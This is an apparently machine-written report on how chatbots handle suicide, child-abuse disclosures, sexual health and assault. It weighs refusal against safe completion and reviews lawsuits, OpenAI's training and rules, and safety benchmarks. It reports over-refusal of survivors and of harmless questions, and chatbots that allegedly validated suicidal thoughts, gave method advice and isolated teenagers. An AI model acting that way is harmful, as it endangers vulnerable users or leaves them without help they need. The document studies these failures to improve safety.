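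Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) raises the question of what happens when a chatbot is the first or only place where a child discloses sexual harm. These disclosures are particularly hard for a safety filter to distinguish from prohibited sexual content about children. A child who describes abuse in plain words may mention their age, body parts and what an adult did, and the prohibited content would include the same details.

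*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's values from the start of training, includes a content policy whose section on sexual violence approves of survivor-centred accounts of assault. But the same section unconditionally bans sexualisation of minors, including explicit depictions and "grooming narratives", and makes no exception for a child's own account. A filter that followed the policy literally could treat a girl's description of how a man groomed her as a violation. The policy is for research on training, so it does not show how any consumer chatbot behaves.

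Developers have good reasons to ban all sexual content involving children, since an adult could pose as a child to obtain it. But a child asking for help doesn't need any sexual content in the reply. The model can tell the child that the abuse is not their fault, help them think of a safe adult or a child helpline to contact, and explain that they may need a doctor quickly. An output classifier could let this reply through while still blocking sexual content. An input classifier that blocks the child's message because of its wording would prevent the model from answering.

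The studies described so far do not show how often this happens. Marcantonio and colleagues excluded research that was only about childhood sexual abuse. The story about Anna involved a teenager, but it concerned a boyfriend, and a researcher wrote it. A more direct test would give a chatbot the same account several times, changing only the age of the person telling it, and compare refusal rates. It would also have to use children's own words, since a child may not know the word "abuse", or may say only that an uncle plays a secret game.

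### When the abuser can read the conversation

Even a good answer can endanger a survivor if the abuser reads it. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues describe the use of digital tools to control, watch or harm a partner as a pervasive form of partner violence. An abuser who knows the passcode to a survivor's phone can open the chat history, and may be able to read it on another device signed in to the same account.

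Developers of specialist chatbots have considered this risk more than most. Of the 25 chatbot designs Marcantonio and colleagues examined, 13 addressed privacy or data security. Some proposals included a disguised icon, extra login steps or a way to lock or delete past conversations. Umibot, an Australian project, warns users that an abusive partner might get access to their phone. Another chatbot, SAFEHaven, begins with privacy tips and asks whether the person is safe. By contrast, a study comparing ChatGPT, Llama and the specialist chatbot AinoAid found that none dealt with privacy adequately.

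Safety features designed for other crises could put survivors in more danger. If a child abused by a parent tells ChatGPT about wanting to die, OpenAI's self-harm alert could go to that parent. An alert could also go to a woman's violent partner if she named him as her trusted contact in ChatGPT before he became violent. These are possible consequences, not reported cases, but a developer could test for them.

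Other people may also see the conversation later. Holden warns that chatbot conversations can become evidence in legal cases, which could matter to a survivor who decides to report the assault. The Nation (2025) reported in August that messages would be preserved indefinitely, even those sent in temporary chats. That may have changed since, but deleting a conversation from a phone does not guarantee that the company has deleted its copy. An abuser who checks the phone could also find the deletion suspicious.

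Refusing to answer does little to reduce these risks, because the survivor's message stays in the chat history whether or not the chatbot answers. A brief warning at the start would help more, especially if it came before the survivor typed the details.

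## When does refusing prevent more harm than it causes?

A refusal prevents harm if the answer would have helped someone hurt themselves and they would not have found the same help elsewhere. The best evidence that an obstacle can save lives comes from cases where governments and engineers made the means of suicide harder to reach for people in a crisis. These results are a starting point for arguing that chatbots should refuse more.

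### Putting the means out of reach

Public health workers use the term "means restriction" for making deadly methods of suicide harder to reach. Many suicidal crises pass, so someone who can't easily reach anything deadly may survive the worst hours. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) reports substantial support for the view that easy access influences which method people choose. If the easiest method is also one of the deadliest, making it harder to reach can save lives even when some people use another method instead.

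*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews of 179 studies. The largest effects came from physical barriers at sites of repeated suicides. The review of these barriers with the highest quality rating pooled 12 studies and found that suicides at the sites fell by 91% (95% confidence interval 73% to 97%). After bans on one group of hazardous products, the better studies found 28% to 61% fewer suicides involving those products and 7% to 45% fewer suicides overall. The overall fall matters more because it means people did not simply switch methods.

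Some people switch to another place or method. One review found that suicides fell by 86% at sites with barriers but rose by 44% at nearby sites. Another pooled seven studies and found no statistically significant rise at other sites, though its best estimate was a 46% increase, with a range from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. When 13 countries made a common household hazard less dangerous, suicides involving it fell in all of them, but suicides by other means rose in eight. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) still concluded from 62 studies in 26 countries that restrictions reduced deaths by the restricted means without an equivalent shift to others.

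Even a slight inconvenience can reduce self-harm. In 1998 the UK reduced the amount of one common household product that shops could sell in a single pack. People could still go to a second shop, yet five of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-harm with the product fell by 11% to 31%. The effect on deaths was less clear. Weak measures don't always work, and outright bans on hazardous products did more than requiring buyers or sellers to have a licence.

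Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality. Nearly all the studies were observational, and the reviews of barriers relied heavily on the same few sites. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but very different restrictions reduced deaths in many countries.

### From objects to information

Supporters of refusal can argue that withholding knowledge of a suicide method works like restricting access to physical means. Someone without that knowledge may choose a less dangerous method, or put off an attempt until the crisis has passed. There is some evidence for this, since suicides by the method a celebrity had used rose by 30% after newspaper reports named it.

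The evidence about the internet is weaker. Some people who died by suicide had searched for methods online, but people who have already decided to die are more likely to search, so the searches may have resulted from that decision rather than led to it. Testing the effect of this information the way researchers study a product ban would mean removing it from one country's internet and counting suicides before and after, which is hardly possible.

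A chatbot's answer does less harm if the information is available elsewhere, but the harm doesn't disappear. The smaller packs in the UK support this, because shoppers could also find the product elsewhere. A chatbot also removes obstacles that remain on the web. Someone using a search engine has to open several pages and decide which to believe, and may come across prevention advice on the way. A chatbot could give one clear answer, fit it to the person's circumstances and respond to follow-up questions at any hour, without anybody noticing.

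The research on means restriction also supports answering some questions that a filter might refuse. A parent who asks how to make the house safer for a suicidal teenager is asking about means restriction at home. Steeg and colleagues covered measures that affect whole populations, not advice to families, so the benefit to one household is an inference. Refusing this parent would still withhold advice based on some of the best evidence in suicide prevention.

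### Deaths after chatbot conversations

Lawsuits over deaths have made the case for refusal more urgent, but no court has tested it yet. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records on an app maker's website, reports that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The table separates what the plaintiffs say from what judges have decided.

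| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a judge has decided | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The Character.AI app caused a 14-year-old's death | Most claims could go ahead | The parties settled, and the case ended in October |
| Three other family suits against Character.AI | Chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content | Nothing about whether the claims are true | The parties settled, and the cases ended in October |
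| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods | Nothing about liability | One of a group of cases before a San Francisco court |
| State suits against OpenAI | The company broke consumer-protection and other laws | Nothing yet | Florida sued in June and eight more states in October |

In October 2024, after her son's death, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, which let the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

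The settlement does not resolve those questions, and its terms are not in the court record. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, for legal and operational reasons, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell or license substantially all its assets, and a court approved the bidding rules on 4 November.

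Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son died by suicide. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the model also allegedly advised him on suicide methods. The parents also say that OpenAI had technology to block conversations, which it used for requests for copyrighted material but not for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

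In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, as they could be, the model gave the same person both referrals and dangerous replies, and counting only the referrals would have made it look safe.

Fortune (2025) reported more suits in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. A California court grouped twelve cases together in February 2026 (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), and by December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would free the company from the strict standards of product liability law. The eight states that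 sued on 14 October filed separately, but they share lawyers and their filings contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The families' complaints are about much more than information on suicide methods. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into philosophical conversations that convinced the boy life was suffering. A filter that removed only details of methods would not have stopped those conversations. Focal News reports a further allegation that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. His family may be right that it should have stopped acting as a philosophy mentor. But a bare refusal at that moment would have left him alone with the question, and some people react badly to refusals.

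The lawsuits can't show how often answers do harm. They concern people who came to harm and whose conversations survived. People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue, and people who came to harm after a refusal usually have none either. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. Even if the families prove every allegation, 33 cases among more than a billion users would establish that such harm can happen, but not how likely it is in a given conversation.

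### The case for a firm rule

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. A model might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

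Long conversations are dangerous even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a model makes dangerous mistakes independently, in one of every 10,000 replies to people in distress. Someone who gets 20 replies has a 0.2% chance of receiving a dangerous one, while someone who gets 3,000 over several months has a 26% chance. The second figure will be higher if mistakes become more common as the conversation goes on. The people who talk to a chatbot most may also be among the loneliest.

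A firm rule offers some protection when a long conversation has influenced how a model replies. For example, a separate program could check every reply for details about suicide methods and block any that contain them, applying the same test to the three-thousandth reply as to the first.

Outsiders can also check a firm rule more easily than a model's judgement. A tester can send thousands of prompts and count how many replies break the rule. Checking judgement requires experts to decide whether each reply suited the person, and experts often disagree. A rule also lets a company tell users, parents and regulators in advance what its chatbot will never do. And if the rule applies whatever reason the user gives, nobody gains by making one up.

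These advantages come from the rule being firm, not broad. "Never give details of methods" is as firm as "never discuss suicide", but it lets the chatbot answer the worried friend. Broad refusals are also not always predictable in practice, since GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to repeat an encyclopedia page and sometimes repeated the same page.

A narrow rule is harder to apply than a total ban. A company can easily tell whether a message mentions suicide, but it is harder to tell when a remark about a dangerous object becomes a detail about a method. A novelist's scene, for example, may or may not contain information that a person at risk could use. A company with a narrow rule will therefore have to decide many borderline cases, and it will get some of them wrong.

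### Weighing the two errors

A little algebra shows how likely harm must be before refusing is better than answering. Let *p* be the chance that a full answer would harm the person asking, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit of the answer to anyone it would not harm. Suppose for now that a refusal does neither good nor harm.

- On average, a full answer is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*.
- Refusing is better if this is below zero, which means that *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.
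- Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*.
- Refusing therefore beats a full answer when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose the harm is 50 times as large as the benefit, so *B* = 1 and *H* = 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. A model that was 97% sure an answer would do no harm should still refuse, if its only options were a full answer and a refusal. This is the strongest case for refusal, because it holds even if very few of the people who ask are at risk.

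These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *B* or *H*, and both depend on the question, as does *p*. Because *p* counts only people whom the answer would leave worse off, it is lower if people would easily have found the same information elsewhere. For a question about the warning signs of suicide, *p* is close to zero, even if many of the people who ask are suicidal.

The choice changes once a partial answer is possible. Suppose that a safe completion keeps a share *k* of the benefit and a share *r* of the harm. On average it is worth *k*(1 − *p*)*B* − *rpH*. The harm it avoids, compared with a full answer, is (1 − *r*)*pH*, and the benefit it gives up is (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)*B*. It beats a full answer when the first of these is larger, and it beats a refusal when its own value is above zero:

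- Better than a full answer: *p* > (1 − *k*)*B* / [(1 − *k*)*B* + (1 − *r*)*H*]
- Better than a refusal: *p* < *kB* / (*kB* + *rH*)

If leaving out the dangerous detail keeps 80% of the benefit and 5% of the harm, then *k* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.05. The lower limit is 0.2/(0.2 + 47.5), or about 0.4%. The upper limit is 0.8/(0.8 + 2.5), or about 24%. Between these limits, a safe completion is the best of the three choices. The table gives the total value for 1,000 people who ask the same question, with the best choice in each row in bold.

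| Chance of harm (*p*) | Full answer | Safe completion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **949** | 797 | 0 |
| 1% | 490 | **767** | 0 |
| 5% | −1,550 | **635** | 0 |
| 15% | −6,650 | **305** | 0 |
| 30% | −14,300 | −190 | **0** |

At 1%, for example, a full answer helps 990 people by 1 unit each and harms ten people by 50 units each, for a net benefit of 990 − 500 = 490. A safe completion has a net benefit of 792 − 25 = 767.

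Someone who favours refusal could object that *H* = 50 is far too low when the harm is a death and the benefit is a moment's reassurance. With *H* = 1,000, the upper limit falls from 24% to 1.6%, and refusal becomes the best choice for many more questions. Making the safe completion safer would answer this objection. If only a thousandth of the harm remains, the upper limit rises to 44%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much danger remains once details about methods are removed. Very little remains in information about warning signs or advice on what to say to a suicidal brother, but it is harder to be sure about a scene in a novel.

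Operational requests are different because removing the dangerous part leaves almost nothing useful. When *k* is close to zero, a safe completion has almost no advantage over refusing. A full answer also has little benefit, since a curious reader loses little by not knowing the details. With *B* = 0.1 and *H* = 50, refusing is better than a full answer once *p* reaches 0.2%. This is the clearest case for refusing, although the model can still respond to the person who made the request.

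### Who is at risk?

So far, *p* has been the same for everyone who asks. A company might do better by detecting who is at risk and refusing only them, but this is hard because people at risk are a small minority.

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a question and 1% of them, or 100 people, are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100. If it has 95% specificity, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, or 495. About 85% of the 585 people it flags are therefore not at risk. Among the 9,415 people it clears, ten are at risk, or about 0.1%.

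A detector this good would be useful. Under the earlier illustrative numbers, if everyone at risk would be harmed by a full answer, people the detector cleared should get a full answer, because their 0.1% risk is below the lower limit of 0.4%. Even people it flagged should get a safe completion rather than a refusal, because their 15% risk is between that limit and the upper limit of 24%.

The result also depends on how common risk is. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same detector screened all weekly users, fewer than 3% of the people it flagged would be in that group. The share of users who show these signs is probably much higher among people who ask about suicide, but nobody has published it for particular questions.

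The questionnaires that clinicians use to detect suicide risk are usually much less accurate than this invented detector. *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of 31 such instruments in adults and measured their accuracy with likelihood ratios. The positive ratio is how often an instrument flags people who later die by suicide, divided by how often it flags people who do not. A ratio of 1 would mean that a flag gives no information about risk, and the review treated anything up to 2 as useless. The negative ratio compares how often the instrument clears people in the same two groups, so lower is better, and the review treated 0.5 or higher as useless. Most instruments fell in the useless range on both ratios.

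A few scales did better. Among patients leaving an emergency department, the screening version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale had a positive likelihood ratio of 10.3 (6.3 to 16.8) and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.7 over the next three months. These ratios imply that it flagged roughly a third of the patients who went on to die, so a low score was not a good reason for reassurance.

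The next table shows how these instruments would compare with the invented detector if each one screened a group in which 1% of people were at risk.

| Detector | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Share at risk among people flagged | Share at risk among people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| Columbia screener, emergency department | 10.3 | 0.7 | 9.4% | 0.7% |
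| An instrument at the edge of the useless range | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

In both real-world rows, everyone falls between 0.4% and 24%, whether or not the instrument flagged them. Under the illustrative numbers, a safe completion would be the best choice for all of them, so the instrument would not change the decision. Screening can still be useful for other reasons, such as deciding whom a clinician should see first.

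Fewer than 1% of people in most groups die by suicide, which makes prediction harder. An earlier review cited by Riblet and colleagues found that only 5.5% of the people flagged by psychological instruments later died by suicide. If one person in 1,000 is at risk, a positive result on a test with a positive likelihood ratio of even 10.3 raises the chance that a person is at risk to only about 1%.

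Screening instruments try to predict a death weeks or years later from a few answers, and the studies of them go back to 1960. A chatbot has the somewhat different task of judging whether a particular reply would be dangerous now, and it can use what the person has just asked for. Someone who writes that they want to die tonight and then makes an operational request has revealed far more than most questionnaires would. In that case *p* may well be above 24%, and the model should refuse without needing a score from a detector. When people have given only faint signs of danger, the research on screening gives little hope of telling who is at risk.

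### If the refusal itself does harm

The calculations so far assume that refusing has no effect on the person. Dropping that assumption changes the results differently depending on who is harmed.

Suppose that a refusal harms everyone a little, for example by making them less willing to ask again. If that harm is 0.2, a fifth of the benefit of a full answer, the threshold for preferring a refusal to a full answer rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%. The upper limit for a safe completion rises from 24% to 30%, so refusal becomes less attractive but is not ruled out.

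The harm that a refusal does to a person at risk, *R*, matters much more. A refusal is then worth −*pR* on average, and it beats a safe completion only when *p* > *kB*/(*kB* + *rH* − *R*). In the example, *rH*, the harm that a safe completion does to a person at risk, is 2.5. If *R* is 1, the upper limit rises to 35%. If *R* is 2.5 or more, refusing is never better than a safe completion, however likely the person is to be at risk. A harm of 2.5 is only a twentieth of what a full answer would do to the same person, so a refusal need not be very harmful to lose its advantage.

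Nobody has measured *R*. It could be negative if the refusal came with a referral that led some people to get help. With *R* at −1, the upper limit falls to 19%, which slightly widens the range in which refusing is the better choice. But a safe completion can include the same phone number, and if the number helps just as much there, the referral is no reason to refuse.

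## What does a calibrated answer look like?

A calibrated response depends on what the person asked, any signs of risk and the person's likely age, not on the topic alone. Describing such a response is easier than producing one, so developers have to train models to do it. OpenAI changed its training for this purpose with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### Rewarding the reply

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at OpenAI. The company had trained its earlier models to comply fully with a request or refuse it, depending on whether they judged it harmful. This made the models sensitive to wording. In one example, an older model, o3, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and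 refused the blunter one.

In the first stage of safe-completion training, a model reads OpenAI's written policy on the subject and either answers in full, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines with a short reason and an alternative. In the second, OpenAI trains the new model on these examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, and two graders score each one from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and the other for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *h* × *s*. A reply can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead.

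Our example is again the parent who asks how to make the house safer for a suicidal teenager and which things in it are most dangerous. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, including the ranking | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Explains what to lock away and hints at the ranking | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Explains what to lock away, without a ranking | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
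| Gives only a crisis line | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The older kind of training would have rewarded the bare refusal if the question had been classed as harmful, but here the refusal gets no more reward than the dangerous answer.

A drawback of multiplying the scores is that a minor policy breach can raise the overall score if it makes the answer more useful. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly obeying the policy, but a reply with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a safety of 0.9 would score 0.90, more than the best reply in the table. Much therefore depends on how severely the safety grader marks minor breaches.

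The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because the two models differed in many ways besides safety training, the researchers also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of replies safe from the version trained with the new method, against 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

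The mistakes also became less serious. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results provide little evidence about suicide, because the harm categories that Yuan and colleagues report are illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and private information. A person who wants to die also differs from one who might misuse chemistry, because they are themselves in danger and a good reply has to do more than withhold information.

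Later research suggests that models are still sensitive to wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task in which only the apparent intent changed. Some models looked safe on average but changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, or gave unsafe answers even in general terms. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and tries to make refusals more constructive. That would improve replies to operational requests, but a worried friend whom the model wrongly refused would still get no answer.

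### OpenAI's written rules

The safety grader can only be as good as the policy it applies. OpenAI publishes its general rules in the Model Spec. The *Model Release Notes* record that OpenAI made safe completion the standard style of refusal in September 2025 and expanded its guidance on mental health that October. The company has since added and revised separate principles for teenagers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) prohibits encouraging or enabling self-harm. It also prohibits some replies that contain no dangerous information. In one example, where a user says they might kill themselves, the unacceptable replies include one that says the model is not a therapist and gives a hotline, one that offers cheerful reassurance, and one that says the model is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The model should "never change or quit the conversation" when someone raises their mental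 health. Both a blanket refusal and a referral-only response to a disclosure therefore break OpenAI's rules.

The rule is different for people who want to hurt others. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a user who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a polite refusal, even to general questions the model would otherwise answer. Filters that refuse suicidal people in the same way are misapplying this rule.

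The Spec distinguishes explaining sex from writing erotica. In one of its examples, someone asks in plain anatomical words what happens during intercourse. The right reply explains the biology, and refusing with "I can't help with generating erotic content" is a violation. Meta's leaked rules for minors, by contrast, reportedly restricted information about abortion.

The Spec's rule on sexual violence is mainly about depictions. The model should not produce scenes of non-consensual sex, except in contexts where sensitive content is appropriate, such as science, history, news or art. This rule does not stop the model from telling a survivor about medical care. Under a separate rule on medical questions, the model should give people information and recommend professional help where needed, without making a definitive diagnosis.

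OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". A framework sets out what a company intends, so users still need tests that show what the model does.

### A procedure

These rules and the research on suicide, sexual health and assault suggest the following order of work for a model.

1. Identify the kind of message. It may be a disclosure, a request for information, a question on someone else's behalf or an operational request. Some messages are more than one of these.
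2. Read the signs of risk in the whole conversation. A stated intention to act tonight matters far more than one sad remark last week.
3. Answer the safe part, starting with anything that has a deadline. Someone in distress may not read to the end.
4. Withhold operational detail without reproach. The model can say briefly what it will not provide. It should not demand a reason first, because people can invent one.
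5. Ask directly about safety if the person has disclosed suicidal thoughts or an assault, or if the context points to danger. The model should ask whether they are in danger, never how they would do it.
6. Offer a human contact that works where the person is. This may mean asking which country they are in. A friend or a clinic may suit someone who would never call a helpline.
7. Keep the conversation open, so that the person can answer the question or say that the suggestion won't work.

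The steps are in the order for deciding how to answer, but the reply may need a different order. In an emergency, the question about safety should come first. Safe messaging guidelines apply at every step.

The example replies below are illustrations, and no one has tested them on users.

### A worried friend

A student writes that a friend has given away her guitar and keeps saying everyone would be better off without her. The student wants to know what to say.

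A blanket refusal to discuss suicide would leave the student with no advice, although nothing in the question is dangerous. A careless answer might say that people often talk like this when they are low, and that the friend probably needs some space. That sounds kind, but it dismisses two warning signs and advises the student to withdraw.

A calibrated reply could be:

> Giving away something she loves and saying people would be better off without her are both warning signs, so please talk to her today. You can ask her plainly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Research hasn't found that asking makes people more suicidal. Let her talk, and don't promise to keep it secret. If she says yes, stay with her or find someone who can, and help keep anything she might use to hurt herself out of reach. If she might act soon, call emergency services. Which country are you in? I can look for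 a crisis line you could call together. And how are you doing?

The reply gives the student words to use, because someone can know the warning signs and still not know how to begin. It mentions dangerous things only in general terms, which is enough for the friend's safety. The last question gives the student a chance to say that they need support too.

### A person who has suicidal thoughts and asks for nothing

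Someone writes that they have been thinking about killing themselves for weeks and just wanted to say it somewhere.

Here a blanket refusal would reject the person's disclosure, since they have not asked for anything the model could withhold. Adding a phone number would improve it only slightly. The careless answer is more tempting because it can sound very caring. The chatbot might tell the person that their hopelessness makes sense after everything they have been through, and that it understands them better than the people who let them down. This validates the hopelessness and gives them a reason to tell nobody else.

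A better reply would be short:

> Thank you for telling me. Weeks is a long time to live with that. Are you in danger of acting on these thoughts today? If you are, please call emergency services now and get someone to stay with you. I'm an AI and can't come over or check on you, so I'd like a person to know about this too. Is there anyone you could tell today? I can help you write the message. If you'd rather talk to someone who doesn't know you, I can look for a line you can call or text if you tell me your country. I'd also like to hear what these weeks have been like.

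The question about today distinguishes a person who needs help within minutes from one who has time to talk. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a similar disclosure doesn't include such a question. It expresses sympathy, suggests contacting someone the user trusts, and lists crisis services in case the user is in immediate danger, but leaves the user to decide whether they are.

If the person answers yes, the next reply should be even shorter and focus on helping them get help, be with another person and move away from anything dangerous. If they ask about a method, the model should decline in a sentence and continue the conversation. If they say they don't want to call anyone, the model can ask what puts them off, since someone who fears a police visit needs a different suggestion from someone who hates talking on the phone.

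### A blunt question about sex

A user writes that the condom split last night, that he came inside her, and asks whether she is screwed.

Her question uses words similar to those in pornography, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary might refuse it as explicit content. She could then lose some of the short time when emergency contraception works best. A careless answer would be that one occasion rarely leads to pregnancy, so she shouldn't worry and can take a test in a few weeks. That is friendly and answers her question, but by the time she takes the test it will be too late for emergency contraception.

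A calibrated reply would use words as plain as hers:

> Not necessarily, but it's important to act today. Emergency contraception works best as soon as possible and can still work up to five days after sex. A pharmacist or sexual health clinic can help. They'll need to know about any other medicines you take, and you can ask them about a copper coil, the most effective option. You'll need a pregnancy test three weeks from now, or sooner if your period is late. If he has HIV or might have it, it's important to ask today about medicine to prevent infection, because it has to start within 72 hours. The clinic can also tell you when to test for other infections. If you tell me roughly where you are, I can help you find one that's open.

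This reply contains no questions about suicidal thoughts or consent because nothing in her message suggests a concern about either. Asking unnecessarily could make an ordinary accident feel shameful. The reply also contains no comments on her language or advice to be more careful next time.

A respectful tone is not enough. In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, mostly students, to use an app that turned articles about reproductive health into quiz questions. The questions were largely inoffensive but tended to test recall and did little to make people think. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which a GPT model's safeguards led it to avoid recommending medicines that the evidence supported. A reply to this user might likewise be polite about condoms but never mention emergency contraception.

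### Someone assaulted yesterday

A user writes that something happened with an ex last night. She said no and he didn't stop, and now she doesn't know what to do.

If the model refuses because the message describes sexual violence, or only tells her to see a professional, she won't learn that some care is urgent. A careless answer might tell her that this was rape and that she must go to the police tonight. She may agree with both statements, but the answer applies a label she hasn't used, makes a decision for her, and doesn't mention medicine.

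The calibrated reply below puts her immediate safety first:

> I'm sorry. You said no, and what he did is not your fault. Are you somewhere safe from him now, and could he read this on your phone or another device? You don't have to decide tonight whether to report it, but some medical care has a time limit. Medicine to prevent HIV has to start within 72 hours, ideally within 24. Emergency contraception works best early but can work up to five days afterwards. An emergency department or sexual assault centre can advise you on both and on any injuries. If you might want them to collect evidence, it helps not to wash yourself or the clothes you wore, but it's still worth going if you already have. Is there someone who could come with you? If you tell me your area, I can look for the nearest service.

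The reply asks about her safety and privacy but not the details of the assault, since a chatbot does not need them to direct her to care. If she says her attacker is in the next room, the chatbot should stop giving medical information and help her get to safety.

### Training a supportive refusal

One way to make replies warmer is to give the model a template. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, designed one for requests that a model should decline. It has four parts:

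- a clear but supportive refusal
- a brief step to calm the situation or help the person cope
- a referral to a relevant service
- a short, supportive closing

The researchers based the second part on established methods such as psychological first aid, safety planning and motivational interviewing. They wrote 14 model responses and matched them to 8,019 prompts from existing safety tests. The prompts covered suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence.

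They then tried two ways of teaching the template to Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model. One was a long set of instructions sent with every message, and the other was fine-tuning (further training on the examples). An AI judge scored replies to 500 new prompts.

| Version | Refused | Gave an outside resource | Relevance (1 to 5) | Overall score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
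| Template instructions | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary instructions | 100% | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The template instructions improved every measure. Fine-tuning made refusals and referrals almost universal but made replies less relevant. The fine-tuned model treated some harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook a victim or witness for the person planning the harm, so a survivor could receive a gentle lecture about responsibility. The fine-tuning data spread 14 responses across thousands of prompts, and the model learned the template better than it learned when to use it.

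The overall score also counts every refusal as a success, because the researchers chose prompts they thought a model should refuse, so it doesn't measure whether the model would answer a worried friend. Barmina and colleagues therefore ran another test, with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. With the template instructions, the model correctly refused 157 of the unsafe prompts, up from 126. But it also wrongly refused 60 of the safe ones, up from 31, even though the instructions told it not to overreact to harmless questions about sensitive topics.

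To check the judge, two people, one of them a doctoral student in psychology, rated 50 of the replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.57 and 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good enough to compare versions of a model when the differences between them are large, but not to trust a single score.

### Testing a whole conversation

PsychoSafe scores one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a chatbot asks a follow-up question or acts on the answer. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses simulated conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the test's scores against clinicians' judgement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026).

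Clinicians created ten fictional users with different levels of suicide risk, some open about their thoughts and others vague. AI models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each lasting up to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, basing each rating on the worst thing the chatbot did in that aspect. The table gives the most common serious failure for each aspect.

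| What the chatbot should do | Most common serious failure | Share of clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notice signs of risk | Missed them | 1.5% |
| Check the risk | Did not establish whether the user had suicidal thoughts or was unsafe | 53.3% |
| Guide the user to human help | Gave no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service | 15.2% |
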